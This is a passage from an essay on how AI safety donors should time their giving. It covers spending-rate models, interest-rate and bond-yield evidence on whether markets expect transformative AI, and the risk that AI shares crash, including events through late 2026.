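A donor who is going to wait anyway has reason to hold different assets from other donors. Suppose AI shares have an even chance of rising tenfold or halving, total spending follows the share price, and the good a dollar does is inversely proportional to total spending. A donor who holds the shares then does 1.0 units of good either way. A donor who holds cash does 0.1 units if the shares soar and 2.0 if they halve, an average of 1.05. Cash comes out slightly ahead, even though the shares have an expected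 growth multiple of 5.25, because it does more good when other donors are short of money. Urgency could still make the shares the better choice.

*When to diversify?* gives similar advice, based on the assumption that altruists as a group hold 30 percent of their wealth in one risky asset. Buying more of that asset then has a large negative mission-correlated return. The post was drafted before the collapse of FTX made this danger clear, and published afterwards.

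### The Cook and Corlouer model

The break-even rule treats the choice as all or nothing, but donors as a group have to decide what fraction of their money to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the best-known attempt to calculate that fraction. It models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

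The funder starts with a stock of money M, about $4 billion in their estimate. Each year it earns a return r, and the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence, meaning some say over how companies and governments develop AI:

change in M = rM − x_R − x_I.

Spending on research adds to a stock of research R, with diminishing returns:

change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R.

The exponent of 0.3 means that twice the spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research a year. The last term accounts for decay, as some research becomes irrelevant when AI methods change. Influence works similarly but has a lower exponent, 0.2, and loses half its strength in about 2.8 years. It also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

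The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness S. The chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year is an S-shaped function of it:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. At low preparedness more work barely helps, in the middle it helps a lot, and near the top little is left to gain. Because the funder doesn't know when AGI will come, the model weights Q in each year by the probability p that AGI arrives that year, discounts it by 2 percent a year for other disasters, and adds up the results. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

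Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3 percent. The table shows roughly what the best plan spends per year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25, 10 or 4 percent chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately.

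| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The bottom row shows the effect of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is far away, the funder saves until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is close, there is no time to save.

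These dates are now outdated. When the two published in October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2040, so the middle column was the mainstream one. A median of 2030 meant AGI was about eight years away, so the left-hand column, with its rates of 25 to 35 percent, is the relevant one for anyone who in late 2026 expects AGI within eight years.

The inputs are less reliable than the structure. Cook admitted spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more", and there are about 40 of them. His estimate of the money available also rested on $32.3 billion of wealth in the wider movement, including $17 billion that belonged to FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried and was gone within weeks. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best fixed rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 percent until 2030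 and 6 percent afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples.

A decent plan is also often only modestly worse than the best one. The best plan usually does 5 to 15 percent better than spending only what the money earns. Compared with spending 4 percent a year forever, it does up to about 39 percent better when the median is 2030, but only 1.55 percent better in the hard case with a median of 2050.

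### The fire alarm

By default, the funder in the model gets no warning of AGI. In another version, Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm" that goes off a known, short time before AGI. The total rises by 36 percent if the funder can then spend 10 percent of the remaining money over six months, and by 56 percent if it can spend 20 percent over a year. They capped the share because funders might doubt the alarm, be unable to sell their assets, or be unable to move the money fast enough.

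The assumed returns, however, weigh against waiting. During the alarm, the exponent on research spending drops to 0.05 and the one on influence spending to 0.1, so ten times as much money produces research only 12 percent faster and influence 26 percent faster. Most of the gain seems to come from having a warning and some money ready, and a bigger fund adds little. Cook and Corlouer also found, to their surprise, that an alarm makes it better to spend more beforehand, probably in part because existing research makes late research more productive in the model.

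Cook and Corlouer gave several reasons for the low exponents. For example, useful technical work may be possible only inside a few highly secure labs, and the labs may grow wary of outsiders. They also listed reasons returns could be better, such as a clearer picture of what AGI looks like. MacAskill's case for waiting amounts to an alarm followed by very high returns, because AI labour would be for sale. The model can represent this, and Cook and Corlouer suggested raising the exponents for anyone who expects a slow takeoff with capable AI tools.

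### How fast returns diminish

The exponent also does much of the work before any alarm. Suppose funders acting together spend a fraction s of their money now and the rest once it has grown by a factor G. Let spending at each date do good in proportion to its size raised to the power η, and let equal spending do equal good at both dates. The best s then satisfies

(1 − s) / s = G^(η / (1 − η)).

With Cook and Corlouer's value of 0.3 for research, funders should spend 27 percent now if the return is tenfold and 12 percent if it is hundredfold. With 0.6, the top of the range Cook and Corlouer thought plausible, funders should spend 3 percent now if the return is tenfold.

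That range covers most of the gap between the 5 percent that MacAskill reportedly favours spending before 2030 and Manifund's 30 to 50 percent. People who agree on the return could still favour very different shares if one of them thinks a big budget does nearly as much good per dollar as a small one. MacAskill expects AI labour to make this true. If he is wrong, 5 percent is hard to justify with a tenfold return, and with a hundredfold return it would require late spending to be about twice as productive as the same spending today. If the same spending does only 0.4 times as much good later, as on the falling schedule in 2029, the best share to spend now with a tenfold return rises from 27 to 58 percent.

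Small donors can treat the rest of the field's spending as given. If other donors are now spending less than the best share of their money, a small donor's next dollar does more good spent today than invested, whatever the return.

Cook and Corlouer's own figures show the same flattening. Starting with ten times the money raises the model's total from 0.32 to 0.67. A tenfold windfall shared by all funders would therefore about double success, even if they had it at the start, with years to spend it.

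### What better timelines are worth

The decision depends heavily on when AGI arrives, so a donor might want to settle that question first. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) compared a short forecast (median 2027) with the Metaculus forecast (median 2039 by December 2022). A funder who went from near certainty about the later date to near certainty about the earlier one, and changed plans, gained about 40 percent in his summary and 35 percent in the worked example. Moving the opposite way gained about 20 percent. His fuller results complicate this a little, because in the hard case the largest gains go to people who were wrongly confident of short timelines.

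Moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in the short forecast hardly altered the best plan, and a shift of less than 10 points brought little or no gain. Cook also thought the field was spending too little even if the later date was right, so the practical advice was the same under either forecast. A donor who is unsure can therefore stop refining the forecast fairly early.

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, gave up on optimising and used a simpler rule for his own donor-advised fund. If he knew when AGI would arrive, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can compound and late gifts benefit from better information. If AGI is equally likely in five years or in ten, he spreads half the money over five years and half over ten, which comes to 15 percent of the starting sum a year for five years and 5 percent a year for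 the next five. With a median of seven years until AGI and a realistic spread, the rule gives about 20 percent of the starting sum in the first year and less later.

A commenter objected that Dickens had left out investment returns, which the commenter thought might be 50 to 100 percent a year for funds that bet on AI. Dickens generally assumes 5 percent after inflation, and he doubted that a few spectacular years are much evidence about the next few. Oddly, including high returns in his rule would increase the amount to give immediately. A donor who plans five equal yearly gifts from a fund that doubles every year can afford to give 52 percent of it immediately, against 20 percent if the fund doesn't grow, because the remaining 48 percent will pay for the other four gifts. If the fund then didn't grow, that 48 percent would still pay for four gifts of 12 percent of the original sum each.

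## Do markets price in transformative AI only once it is obvious?

A share is a claim on everything a company will ever pay out, so its price moves when investors change their minds about the future, even if the company's profits haven't changed. Whether AI investments pay off in time therefore depends largely on when other investors come to expect transformative AI.

Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if transformative AI arrives and $20 if it doesn't. Ignoring interest and risk, investors who see a 5 percent chance of arrival will pay $69. The price then rises with their confidence:

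| Chance investors give to transformative AI | Share price | Rise from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $69 | – |
| 20% | $216 | 3.1-fold |
| 50% | $510 | 2.4-fold |
| 90% | $902 | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | $1,000 | 1.1-fold |

Suppose a donor buys a stock at $69, when investors put the chance of transformative AI at 5 percent. If the donor sells when investors put the chance at 50 percent, perhaps years before the AI exists, the donor has 7.4 times the original money. Holding from 90 percent to certainty adds only 11 percent. But if investors stay at 5 percent until the AI arrives, the price jumps from $69 to $1,000 that day, too late for the donor to use the gain.

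The table also shows a limit on the gain a donor can expect. If investors already see a 50 percent chance, the share can at most double. Anyone who expects a tenfold gain has to believe that investors now give very little weight to a future that is quite likely. The efficient-market argument is that such a large mistake shouldn't last, because thousands of professionals look for mispriced assets, and any who knew better would keep buying until the price was right.

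### Why investors might be late

Many investors may not expect transformative AI soon. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist after 2070. The answers are now old and depended on the question's wording, but investors have probably listened more to economists than to AI researchers.

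Investors who do believe it may have too little money to move the price, or may be unable to hold their positions long enough. Economists call these obstacles limits to arbitrage. Suppose a trader expects interest rates to soar and bets against a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If the bond's yield, the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, falls from 2.75 to 1.75 percent, the price rises 34 percent. The trader loses that much and may have to close the bet, missing the gain if rates soar five years later.

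Investors may also value money less in the futures where AI shares do best, because they expect to be dead or extremely rich in those futures. In finance theory, the price of an asset is the average of M × Y over possible futures, where Y is what the asset pays and M is how much investors value a dollar in that future compared with a dollar today. If investors value a dollar in the AI future a third as much as a dollar today, they will pay only $177 for the share above at 50 percent odds, although it will be worth $510 on average.

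No investor in this example has made a mistake. The share is a bargain only for someone who values money in the AI future more than other investors do, as a safety donor may. But the gain comes late, because even investors who were certain of the AI future would pay only $333, and the price would reach $1,000 only as that future arrived. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might pay extra for AI shares as insurance, which would make the shares less of a bargain for donors.

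Investors who want three dollars in a future with transformative AI for every dollar they give up now are asking for a high interest rate. We can check whether investors behave this way by looking at interest rates.

### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the test in a January 2023 blog post. It uses the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In the simplest economic models this rate is

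r = ρ + σg,

where g is the growth rate of people's consumption, σ measures how much they want to keep consumption even over time, and ρ measures how much they prefer the present, including the chance that they won't be alive later. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent, raising growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would raise the real rate from 3 to 31 percent. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either, so a high risk of extinction would also push the rate up.

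Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, and even AI that goes well can lower their price, because higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. If the rate rose from 3 to 31 percent, a company's profits ten years out would have to be 11 times larger to keep the same present value. This is a problem for a donor who expects AI shares to soar once investors believe in explosive growth, because the companies would have to collect a large part of that growth soon.

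Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. They found a similar link in forecasts for 89 countries. To test whether expected growth affects rates, they also looked at bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth, and found that rates rose. But all this evidence comes from ordinary growth rates, far below 30 percent a year.

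The evidence on extinction is more indirect. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Unlike people facing extinction, the people in both studies expect the world to go on after they die, and most can still leave money to someone. Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates.

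The US 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6 percent at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making a huge mistake. They thought markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years, and that if investors were wrong, at least $1 trillion could be made in US government bonds alone.

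### What a low rate rules out

That conclusion is too strong for longer periods, because investors may be unsure. Suppose a bond pays $1 in T years, but with probability p money will be worthless to its owner by then. Investors will pay only (1 − p) times as much for it, which raises the yearly rate by about −ln(1 − p) / T. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Chance that money is worthless by the payment date | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
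| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

A low 10-year rate is good evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI within ten years. A 30-year rate is much weaker evidence, since even a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within 30 years adds only 2.3 percentage points to it. The estimate also depends on what the rate would be without AI, which nobody knows. If a 30-year rate is 2.75 percent, the formula gives a 20 percent chance of transformative AI if the rate would otherwise be 2 percent, and a 41 percent chance if it would otherwise be 1 percent.

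Forecasters who expect human-level AI soon still have to explain why long-term real interest rates aren't much higher. Since autumn 2023, Metaculus users have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95 percent. If investors agreed and expected that AI to make money worthless, the real rate on a bond maturing in 2040 would be more than 15 percentage points higher than otherwise. The actual rate is far below that. Either investors disagree with the forecasters, or people don't expect human-level AI to make them extremely rich or kill them by 2040.

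Some economists reject the interest rate test itself. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Tyler Cowen objects that growth can take different forms. For example, if growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as drugs that add decades of life, people may still value an extra dollar highly after they become rich. They would then keep saving, and Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates might not move in this case. Critics also doubt that people who expect extinction would borrow to live lavishly, since many would plan for the futures in which they survive.

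Unequal gains are a bigger problem. Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that the rich would set interest rates, because they own most of the wealth, and that growth of 30 percent a year would have to benefit nearly everyone. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) seemed to support them. In its model, wealthier people control more of the AI labour when it arrives, so everyone competes to get rich first, and interest rates rise before the AI exists.

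A year later the same economist built a model with the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The people who hold safe bonds may gain little from AI, or lose their wages, so they want to save more. The extra annual return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 percent to more than 20. If this model is right, low interest rates can coexist with both transformative AI and very high returns for shareholders. Donors who hold shares because they distrust the bond market's forecast would then be right to hold them, but low rates would not be evidence that the bond market is wrong about AI.

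### Interest rates through 2026

Real rates have risen since the test appeared. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still considered that within historical norms and far below what explosive growth would require. He thought the rate ruled out explosive growth soon, but that it couldn't be used to distinguish 5 percent growth from 2 or 3 percent.

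The rise from 1.6 to 2.75 percent is as large as the formula above would predict if investors had gone from seeing no chance of transformative AI within 30 years to seeing a 29 percent chance. But many other things could have caused it. The Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation, and Zawya reported in late 2025 that investors might be asking for extra return because of political uncertainty and possible future inflation.

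Ordinary government bond yields, which include expected inflation, also rose. In May 2026 the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007, according to Traders Union's *AI debt boom lifts long-term U.S. Treasury yields*. It then eased a little, but on 3 September MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) described long-term yields as at multiyear highs.

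Some investors blame the AI companies' borrowing for the rise in yields. One fund manager in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) estimated the companies' investment at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and compared it to a federal stimulus package. PIMCO, a large bond investor, thinks this effect is exaggerated and that yields rose mainly because people expected higher rates from the Federal Reserve. Even if the borrowing did raise yields, that would show only that a few companies want to build data centres now, not that their lenders expect the economy to grow 30 percent a year.

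Chow and colleagues suggested betting that real rates would rise. Someone who did so at the end of 2022 by betting against a bond with a single payment in 30 years would have gained about 29 percent of the bond's initial price by March 2026, before costs. This is a decent result, but far from the tenfold gains that donors hope for.

### Bond yields around new AI models

The level of interest rates reflects many things besides AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked instead at how US government bond yields change when AI news arrives. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, starting with ChatGPT in November 2022 and ending in December 2025. They measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, then did the same with 30 days.

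Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Because many other things move bonds, the study compared this result with 5,000 sets of dates picked at random from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the chance of seeing so large a move on random dates was about 4 percent over the shorter window and 13 percent over the longer one. A stricter test gave 8 and 15 percent.

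The pattern is clearer when the releases are split by how forecasts changed. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier, but didn't change significantly around the other 13, where forecasters moved it later. The result also held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single release date, though not always when they dropped two or three.

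The fall in yields surprised people, because the interest-rate test predicts that good news about AI raises them. In a simple model, the fall after an average release means that investors cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly probability they assign to extinction or extreme abundance by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the cuts in that probability would total 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with at least a 2.9 percent chance each year, or nearly 60 percent over 30 years. The 30-year real rate averaged 0.7 percent in 2022, so without that expectation it would have been about −2.2 percent. This is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi looked for other explanations.

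One explanation is unequal gains, as in Maresca's second model. Another is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain in safe assets. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes US government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi doubted this because the cost of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases. None of these explanations requires investors to expect slower growth.

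People have therefore read the same study in opposite ways. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question "No" when an earlier version of the study came out. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves bonds that are not directly related to AI. Those bond movements show only that investors expect AI to matter for the whole economy, which is much weaker than expecting another industrial revolution.

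A replication weakens the result further. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, bringing the total to 47. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The change across all the models together was roughly zero. The difference between open and closed releases didn't depend on the models' quality, closeness to the frontier or country of origin.

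Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, so that fewer people need safe savings. The pattern may also come from chance or from the timing of releases, since the samples are small and the effects on yields are estimated over overlapping windows. Either way, donors can't make much money from it, because a yield change of 0.1 percentage points moves the price of a bond that pays in 30 years by only about 3 percent.

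### How quickly shares react

Andrews and Farboodi ran the same test on the S&P 500 and on Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the labs. Neither moved unusually, apart from short periods early in the window. Nvidia's price rose enormously over those three years, but the rise wasn't concentrated around the releases of better models.

This test can't distinguish between two explanations that imply very different price lags. Investors may have known what was coming, because outside testers often get models early. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. In that case the lag is near zero. Or investors may react mainly to sales and orders, which follow new abilities by months, so the lag is long.

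The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and anyone could download it that day. Nvidia's shares fell a week later, on 27 January, losing a record $589 billion in value, and Björkegren notes that people attributed the fall to R1. Investors took a week to react to public information relevant to one of the most closely watched companies in the world. Nvidia fell on news of AI progress, probably because R1 made people doubt that AI needed so many expensive chips. A donor who held Nvidia shares as a hedge against fast progress would have lost money on this advance.

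In February 2026 the financial research firm Citrini published an essay written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI has replaced office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. The essay spread widely, and US shares fell at about the same time. Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead financial markets look. But the essay contained hardly any new facts, so if it did cause the fall, many investors hadn't thought the scenario through before. Investors' attention can therefore shift suddenly. Such a shift can also lower the broad stock market, so a donor who wants to gain from it needs to own the companies that profit from AI.

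A one-week lag in prices matters only in the last months of the decisive period. Investors' disbelief can last for years, and studies of release dates can't measure how long, because they cover only the days when some investors change their minds.

### How much the market might be missing

Forethought's range of 10- to 100-fold depends on investors doubting that transformative AI is coming. A more detailed estimate from mid-2026 puts AI companies at 4 percent of the world's wealth and projects that they will reach 60 percent by the time of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That is a 15-fold rise in an average AI investor's share of world wealth, after allowing for new shares the companies issue. According to the same estimate, a very skilled investor who borrows to buy more and pays no tax could reach about 400-fold.

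Measuring gains as a share of world wealth makes the claims easier to check. If AI companies together make up 4 percent of world wealth, an investor who earns the average return on them can't increase their own share of world wealth more than 25-fold, even if AI companies come to own everything. A 100-fold return in dollars would therefore require either total wealth to grow at least fourfold over the same period or the investor to do better than the average AI company.

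Today's 4 percent share implies that investors see only about a 7 percent chance of the 60 percent outcome, if AI companies would otherwise be worth almost nothing and investors value money equally in every future. A donor who puts the chance at one in three should expect a fivefold gain on average, while one who shares the market's view should expect none. The companies would be worth something even without superintelligence, so investors may see an even smaller chance. The price might also be low because investors would value money less in a future with superintelligence, in which case much of the gain would come only at the end.

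Spending by big technology companies suggests that their managers expect profits to grow a lot. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and planned to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that spending this much would risk bankruptcy unless profits grew to match, which implies that the companies expect such growth. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the result as high expected growth with large uncertainty. But managers can be wrong, and a company may invest partly because it fears falling behind its competitors. Separately, AI shares may already be too expensive.

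Halperin suggests a middle possibility, in which AI companies keep growing very fast while the economy has something like the boom of the late 1990s. Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose about tenfold in a year. AI shares could do well in this case even though transformative AI would still be decades away. A donor would need the money less urgently and have more time to spend it.

The 400-fold figure drew stronger objections. It assumes about 27 times more growth than the average AI investment provides, and its author acknowledged that it was unstable and not properly justified. The author cited as support two AI-focused hedge funds, one run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, that had supposedly grown about fivefold a year. Critics replied that the other fund had grown far less, and that neither was likely to sustain such growth because a fund runs out of good small investments as it gets bigger.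 AI safety donors may soon have more than $100 billion between them, far too much to put into a few small bets.

Part of the 60 percent may also belong to companies that don't exist yet, or that stay private until they have grown a lot. People who buy AI shares today would miss that part.

Borrowing adds a different risk. An investor who buys $2 of shares with $1 of their own money loses everything if the price halves, even if it later rises 15-fold. The critics warned that someone who borrows heavily could be ruined if events differ only slightly from what they expected, for instance if AI arrives two years late.

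The estimate also counts gains up to the arrival of superintelligence, but a donor who worries about losing control of it may need the money sooner. If the 15-fold rise took four years at a steady rate, selling a year early would give a 7.6-fold rise.

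## What if prices run ahead of capabilities and fall?

A share price that rises years before transformative AI arrives can also fall before then. Suppose a donor's $100 million in AI shares triples while investors are excited, then loses 78 percent of its value, as the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index did after March 2000. Unless the donor sold before the fall, $66 million is left. If the decisive period begins at that point, the donor has less to give than at the start, even if AI has progressed exactly as expected.

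### The dot-com crash

The internet succeeded, but most people who invested in it at the peak lost money for years. About half of American adults used the internet in 2000, and more than four-fifths did by 2015. The Nasdaq closed at 5,049 on 10 March 2000, fell to 1,114 by 9 October 2002, and didn't close above its old peak until April 2015.

Even the surviving companies' shares were slow to recover. Amazon's fell by more than 90 percent and took almost ten years to regain their 1999 high, although its sales grew every year. Shares of Cisco, which made equipment that carried internet traffic, fell by almost 90 percent and didn't pass their 2000 peak until December 2025.

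People who had bought before the boom did better. Someone who bought the Nasdaq index at the end of 1994, when it stood at 752, had 6.7 times their money at the peak and still had about 1.5 times at the bottom in 2002. Early holders of Anthropic shares are in a similar position, since a crash would probably leave them rich but with much less to give.

### A bubble without mistakes

Pástor and Veronesi proposed a two-part explanation for such episodes that doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Most people instead blame irrational investors.

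First, uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable. If a company's profit of $1 grows by 10 percent a year, it will be $6.73 in 20 years. If the growth rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent, the average profit in 20 years is $19.67, because the good case gains far more than the bad case loses. This extra value shrinks as investors learn what a technology can do. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) concluded that AI shares will become cheaper relative to profits as the economic importance of AI becomes clearer.

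*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) provides the second part. While only a few small companies are trying out a new technology, investors can spread the risk of its failure across many shares, so they don't ask for extra return to bear it. Once the whole economy seems likely to adopt the technology, everyone's wealth depends on how well it works. Investors can't diversify that risk away, so they pay less for the same expected profits. Good news about the technology therefore pushes prices up by raising expected profits and down by raising risk. In the model, the first effect is stronger early on and the second may be stronger later.

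The size of the second effect follows from a formula in the model. Compare the price of a new-technology share if wide adoption happened today with its price if wide adoption could never happen, keeping the company's expected profits the same:

ln(price if never / price if today) = γ × A² × σ².

Here γ measures how much investors dislike risk, and σ is their uncertainty about how much the technology will raise yearly productivity growth. A is a little less than the number of years left, or about 17 when 20 years remain. With the model's γ of 4, immediate adoption makes the share 38 percent cheaper if the uncertainty is 2 percentage points, but only 11 percent cheaper if it is 1 point. The price falls most when the economy adopts a technology quickly, while people still know little about it, and many AI safety donors expect AI to arrive that way.

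In Pástor and Veronesi's model, shares reach their lowest point when wide adoption of a new technology becomes certain. They date that moment to 2002 for the internet and to around 1857 for American railways. If AI followed the same pattern, donors would be poorest just as AI spread through the economy.

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model and found that the crash depends on an artificial assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Shortly before that date, a little good news can turn adoption from unlikely to nearly certain, and the price adjusts to the extra risk all at once. If companies can adopt whenever they like, good news brings the expected adoption date forward gradually, so the price also adjusts gradually and, with the model's standard settings, keeps rising. This version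 produced a bubble only with settings that Gutierrez and Ready considered implausible.

They also found that the dot-com crash doesn't fit the model. Under the model, prices should have fallen while profits were still improving, but internet companies' profits fell too. AI companies' share prices and profits rose together from late 2022 to the end of 2025, with no sign of the predicted fall in prices. The objection is convincing, and it removes the strongest theoretical reason to expect a crash exactly when AI takes off. It doesn't make a crash for ordinary reasons, such as disappointing profits, any less likely.

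### How often booms end in crashes

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for every case since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases they found, 21 ended in a crash, defined as a fall of 40 percent or more at some point in the next two years. The table shows how often crashes followed rises of different sizes, with figures for foreign markets as a check.

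| Rise over the previous two years | US industries that crashed | Foreign sectors that crashed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any (the average for all periods) | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Returns averaged about zero in the two years after an industry's stock price doubled. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42 percent on average, and the other 19 gained 46 percent. An average return of zero doesn't justify waiting if safety money loses any value in the meantime.

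Selling at the first sign of a boom can also mean missing gains. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices first rose another 30 percent on average and peaked about six months after the doubling. In 17 of those cases, the industry's share prices then fell at least 20 percent in a single month. Crashes were more likely when volatility had risen sharply, companies had sold many new shares, or the price rise had sped up near the end.

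Forty cases is a small sample, and many come from the same few episodes. Four of the industries, for example, were part of the dot-com boom. None of the booms led to transformative AI, so a donor with good reason to expect it can discount these figures somewhat. But investors in 1999 also had good reason to think the internet would change the world, and internet stocks crashed even though they were right.

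### The sell-off of November 2026

US shares were already expensive in the summer of 2026. In August the Shiller ratio, which compares share prices with average profits over the previous ten years, was 41, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Its long-run average is about 17, and its dot-com peak was 44.

Prices then fell sharply in November. American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections on 3 November. By 6 November, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported a 4.4 percent fall in the S&P 500, and the Nasdaq had dropped more than 10 percent from its recent high. Nvidia then lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for part of the month because of a scandal over his private life.

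The S&P 500 fell for the sixth day in a row on 19 November, the day Anthropic listed, though Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their $83 offering price. Gulf News reported that traders feared heavy selling by insiders, some of whom could sell a tenth of their locked-up shares immediately. That week, the economist and former White House adviser Jared Bernstein put the Nasdaq 18 percent below its peak in his *AI Bubble Update*. Chip companies had roughly doubled in value and then lost 43 percent, enough to count as a crash by the definition in *Bubbles for Fama*.

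Much of the fall then reversed. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares rose 31.5 percent in one day. Anthropic's shares kept falling until 25 November, when they touched $73.85, but by 3 December they had reached a record $122.18, as CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported. A donor with $100 million of Anthropic shares at the offer price would have had $89 million on 25 November and $147 million eight days later. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributed much of the earlier loss to investors' mood, so neither price is strong evidence of how fast AI was progressing.

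The recovery was uneven. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4 percent after reports that Nvidia would delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, fell to their lowest price in more than three years. The S&P 500 ended the day only 1.7 percent above its close on the day Anthropic listed.

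### Is it a bubble?

Whether AI shares look like a bubble depends on the measure. In Sofokleous10's *Ρουμπινί* (2026), an article in Greek, the economist Nouriel Roubini found that prices were far lower relative to expected profits than in 2000. The Shiller ratio gives nearly the opposite impression.

| Measure | Around the dot-com peak | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shiller ratio for US shares | 44 | 41 (August) |
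| S&P 500 price divided by expected yearly profits | more than 24 | about 17 (December) |
| Same ratio for the leading equipment maker | more than 100 (Cisco) | about 11 (Nvidia) |

Part of the difference is timing, since the August figure predates the sell-off. But the Shiller ratio also uses average profits from the past ten years, which makes companies with fast-growing profits look expensive. Ratios based on expected profits can make companies look too cheap, because a boom can inflate expectations. Nvidia's profits come from other companies' spending on data centres, and Nvidia finances some of its own customers. If that spending fell and Nvidia's profits halved, its ratio of 11 would become 22 at the same share price.

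Roubini also argues that large, very profitable companies and fast-growing labs are driving this boom, whereas hundreds of companies without real revenue drove the dot-com boom. He adds that demand for computing power is growing faster than supply, while the supply of railways and fibre-optic cables grew faster than demand.

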